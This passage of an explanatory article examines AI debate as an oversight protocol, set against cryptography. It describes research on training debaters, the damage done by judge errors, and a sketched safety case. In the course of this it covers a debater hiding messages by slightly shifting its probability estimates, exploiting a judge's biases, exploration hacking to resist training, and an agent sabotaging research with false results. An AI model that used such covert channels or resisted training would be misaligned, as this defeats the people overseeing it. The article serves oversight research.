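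Beth Barnes, who led the 2019 experiments on obfuscated arguments, thinks prover-estimator debate should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and Barnes saw the problem as how to do this without also ignoring honest arguments. Pfau thought the result should matter more to the many people who had not seen the problem this way.

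Barnes sees two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because an honest debater usually has a short, stable argument. The honest debaters in 2019 may have relied on too few independent lines of evidence. The second is that someone may design a protocol for determining whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Barnes wants experiments with well-trained human judges to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

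Debate has an advantage over cryptography when its assumption fails. Alice and Bob will keep using a cipher that Eve has secretly learned to break, but when a prover has only an unstable argument, prover-estimator debate rejects it. People then lose a useful answer but don't accept a false one, unless the same mistake affects most of the evidence.

### Can training find the honest strategy?

In cryptography, Alice and Bob can encrypt by running a program exactly as written. Only Eve's behaviour is unknown, and the security proof covers every feasible attack. In AI debate, nobody can write the honest debater's program, because the training is meant to produce that honesty.

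Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium. There, Alice commits to a strategy, Bob chooses the best response to it, and Alice could not do better by committing to another. Li and colleagues describe a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. They expect this to make training more stable. Neither result proves that training will find the honest strategy.

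Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debaters. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct for a multiple-choice question from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of up to several thousand words. The debaters, Alice and Bob, started as copies of Llama 3.2, a small language model with one billion parameters. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided each final claim.

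Training ran for up to 100 rounds. After each round, the researchers adjusted Bob to lower his Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability he gave a subclaim and the judge's verdict. A verdict of true counted as 1 and false as 0, so always answering 50% would score 0.25. Every fifth round, they also adjusted Alice by reinforcement learning, rewarding her for exposing Bob's errors and for making arguments that led to correct answers.

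Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her behaviour also hardly moved away from that of the original model. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. Guan and Hou compare the results with what the theory assumes:

| Assumption | What they observed |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's probabilities are well calibrated | His Brier score fluctuated without consistent improvement |
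| Arguments split into stable subclaims | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each debater learns the best response to the other | Alice barely changed, and her reward was negative or near zero |
| The judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou say these failures are structural and not due to the models' size, but their own list of limitations makes this hard to accept. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and nothing in the training directly rewarded sensible subclaims. In one debate, the three-billion-parameter Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though he had the passage. If Alice can't write a relevant subclaim and Bob can't judge one, their debates are a poor test of whether honesty is the better strategy. The experiment also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.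 Guan and Hou don't regard it as a refutation of the theory, but it shows that training can fail even when the rewards follow the theory closely.

### Is AI's advantage computational?

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think that debate theory has modelled the wrong kind of advantage. It usually assumes that AI systems can solve problems that are computationally too hard for people. But Lechner and colleagues doubt that any computer, including an AI system, will efficiently solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. The 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 don't change this, since their running time is still far above polynomial. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. AI's main advantage over people may therefore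 be what it has learned.

Prover-estimator debate partly answers this objection, because its theorem doesn't require Alice to solve any particular class of hard problems. The theorem starts from whatever set of functions she can compute, which can include everything a neural network has learned, and gives Bob access to the same set. Irving describes this set as the heuristics that the two debaters share.

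Alice may still be unable to turn what she has learned into an argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, acknowledge that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. They think this is especially likely in AI research, where an experienced researcher may recognise a promising experiment without being able to prove its promise. Step-by-step arguments for such knowledge might also be enormous.

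The theorem also doesn't cover how the debaters learn what the judge will accept. In Lechner and colleagues' model, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, and competing can make it harder. In one example, opponents who each minimise their avoidable losses can give the wrong answer half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. No similar result is possible in encryption, where Eve has no reason to help Alice. But cooperation assumes both AI systems are working towards the right answer, and debate exists because people can't assume this.

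### A judge who makes mistakes

Bob decrypts messages by arithmetic, and if he gets one wrong, he can still read the next. In debate training, however, each verdict affects how the debaters argue afterwards. Lechner and colleagues show how much damage a few wrong verdicts can do, even if the debaters cooperate.

In one example, every question has the same answer, yes or no, but the debaters don't know which. They can conduct each debate in four ways, three of which lead the judge to the right answer and one to the wrong answer. They don't know in advance which way is misleading, and it can change from question to question. If the judge always follows these rules, the debaters can soon work out the answer from the majority of verdicts, and they make fewer than nine mistakes on average.

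Now suppose that in a random third of the rounds, the judge gives the wrong answer whatever the debaters do. The probability of a correct verdict drops to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts are no more informative than coin tosses. Over 300 rounds, the judge makes about 150 mistakes, about 100 in the corrupted rounds and about 50 in the rest.

A judge's wrong verdicts can cause more mistakes on harder problems. Let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best non-random strategy can make while learning from a reliable judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d, there are problems where k wrong verdicts force any learner to make on the order of dk mistakes. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average.

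In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after each guess, and k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes. For a difficulty of 20 and 100 wrong labels, the usual formula gives about 165 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. For debate, the corresponding figure is on the order of 2,000. A debater sees only the verdict on one debate, not the right answer.

The lower bound applies to problems that Lechner and colleagues constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't predict how often real debaters would go wrong. It also doesn't assume that anyone is exploiting the judge's mistakes. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people systematically judged claims with a negative tone to be less likely. Alice could choose claims that trigger this bias. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or copy the judge's inconsistent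 probabilities, and Alice could score against him either way. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem. UK AISI asks whether a protocol could let Bob block questions that exploit it.

### Information that a correct debate can leak

Semantic security protects every fact about a message, whereas the guarantee for debate covers only whether the final answer is correct. The debaters can therefore choose among many honest arguments for that answer.

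*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, correctly argues that it is, but she selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms a belief about the cause, which nobody had asked the debaters to examine.

The room for hidden messages has been measured in the version of doubly-efficient debate that treats human judgement as random. At each step, the debater Alice estimates the probability of a yes, and the protocol draws a yes or no using her estimate. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because even honest estimates are inexact. Alice can therefore shift all her estimates slightly up to send one hidden message or slightly down to send another. For the most stable conclusions, she can shift them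 by almost 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points, while changing her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point.

A shift this small can't be detected in a short debate, but the information it reveals grows with the number of steps. If each step would otherwise be a fair coin toss, someone who counted the results of six million steps could correctly tell, about 98% of the time, which way Alice had shifted her estimates. If the shift were twice as large, they would need only a quarter as many steps.

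Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also be allowed to challenge Alice's average error over many steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, this catches a constant shift of 1/15,000. If Alice shifts her estimates that much, she wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge must do more work to check a whole window, and Alice can still use a smaller shift, though at just under 1/15,000 she needs about 40 times as many steps to reveal as much as before.

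In other cases the judge must not learn the evidence. An employer may need to know that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records, and a drug company may want to prove that a molecule passes certain tests without revealing its structure. For ordinary computations, cryptographers can do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that a claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no such method works for every computation that depends on an outside oracle, such as a physician or a laboratory.

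To order a test, the judge has to tell the laboratory which molecule to test. If the judge never had Alice's molecule tested, Alice could pick one at random, invent good results for it and otherwise behave honestly. A judge who can catch her must therefore learn which molecule it is. A second debater doesn't help, because if both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, the judge still has to learn it to order the test.

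The laboratory could solve this by signing its results. Alice could then prove that she has valid signed results for a molecule without revealing which one, if hash collisions are hard to find. This replaces trust in an honest debater with trust in the laboratory, which sees the molecule and must sign only genuine results.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A security proof alone doesn't make a cipher safe, because the device running it can still leak the key, as some smart cards did through their power use. Engineers in several industries set out the whole argument for a system's safety in a safety case, which combines claims and evidence about how people will actually use the system. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for instance by producing false results. In their sketch, the company limits what the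 agent can do by running it in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The agent then sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre.

Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment because training continues.
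4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, which also requires stable arguments and human judges without large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues have only weak theoretical evidence for the first claim. Researchers can find Stackelberg equilibria efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that.

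The AI system might also resist its own training by not trying certain good strategies, so that the training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards in this way, but say that nobody yet knows how to obtain it. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, they would take that as evidence that she had not been exploration hacking.

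The fourth claim limits the approach to settings where a few mistakes cannot do great damage. Suppose one bad decision costs at most $1,000 and the company retrains the agent after every 500 decisions. The agent could then cause up to $500,000 of damage before the next correction, which is acceptable only if far more than that is at stake overall. If a single decision could be catastrophic, a low average error rate would not be enough.

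Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly to AI safety cases, including theirs, because AI researchers have tended to treat a safety case as a justification to write once the system is ready to deploy. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.
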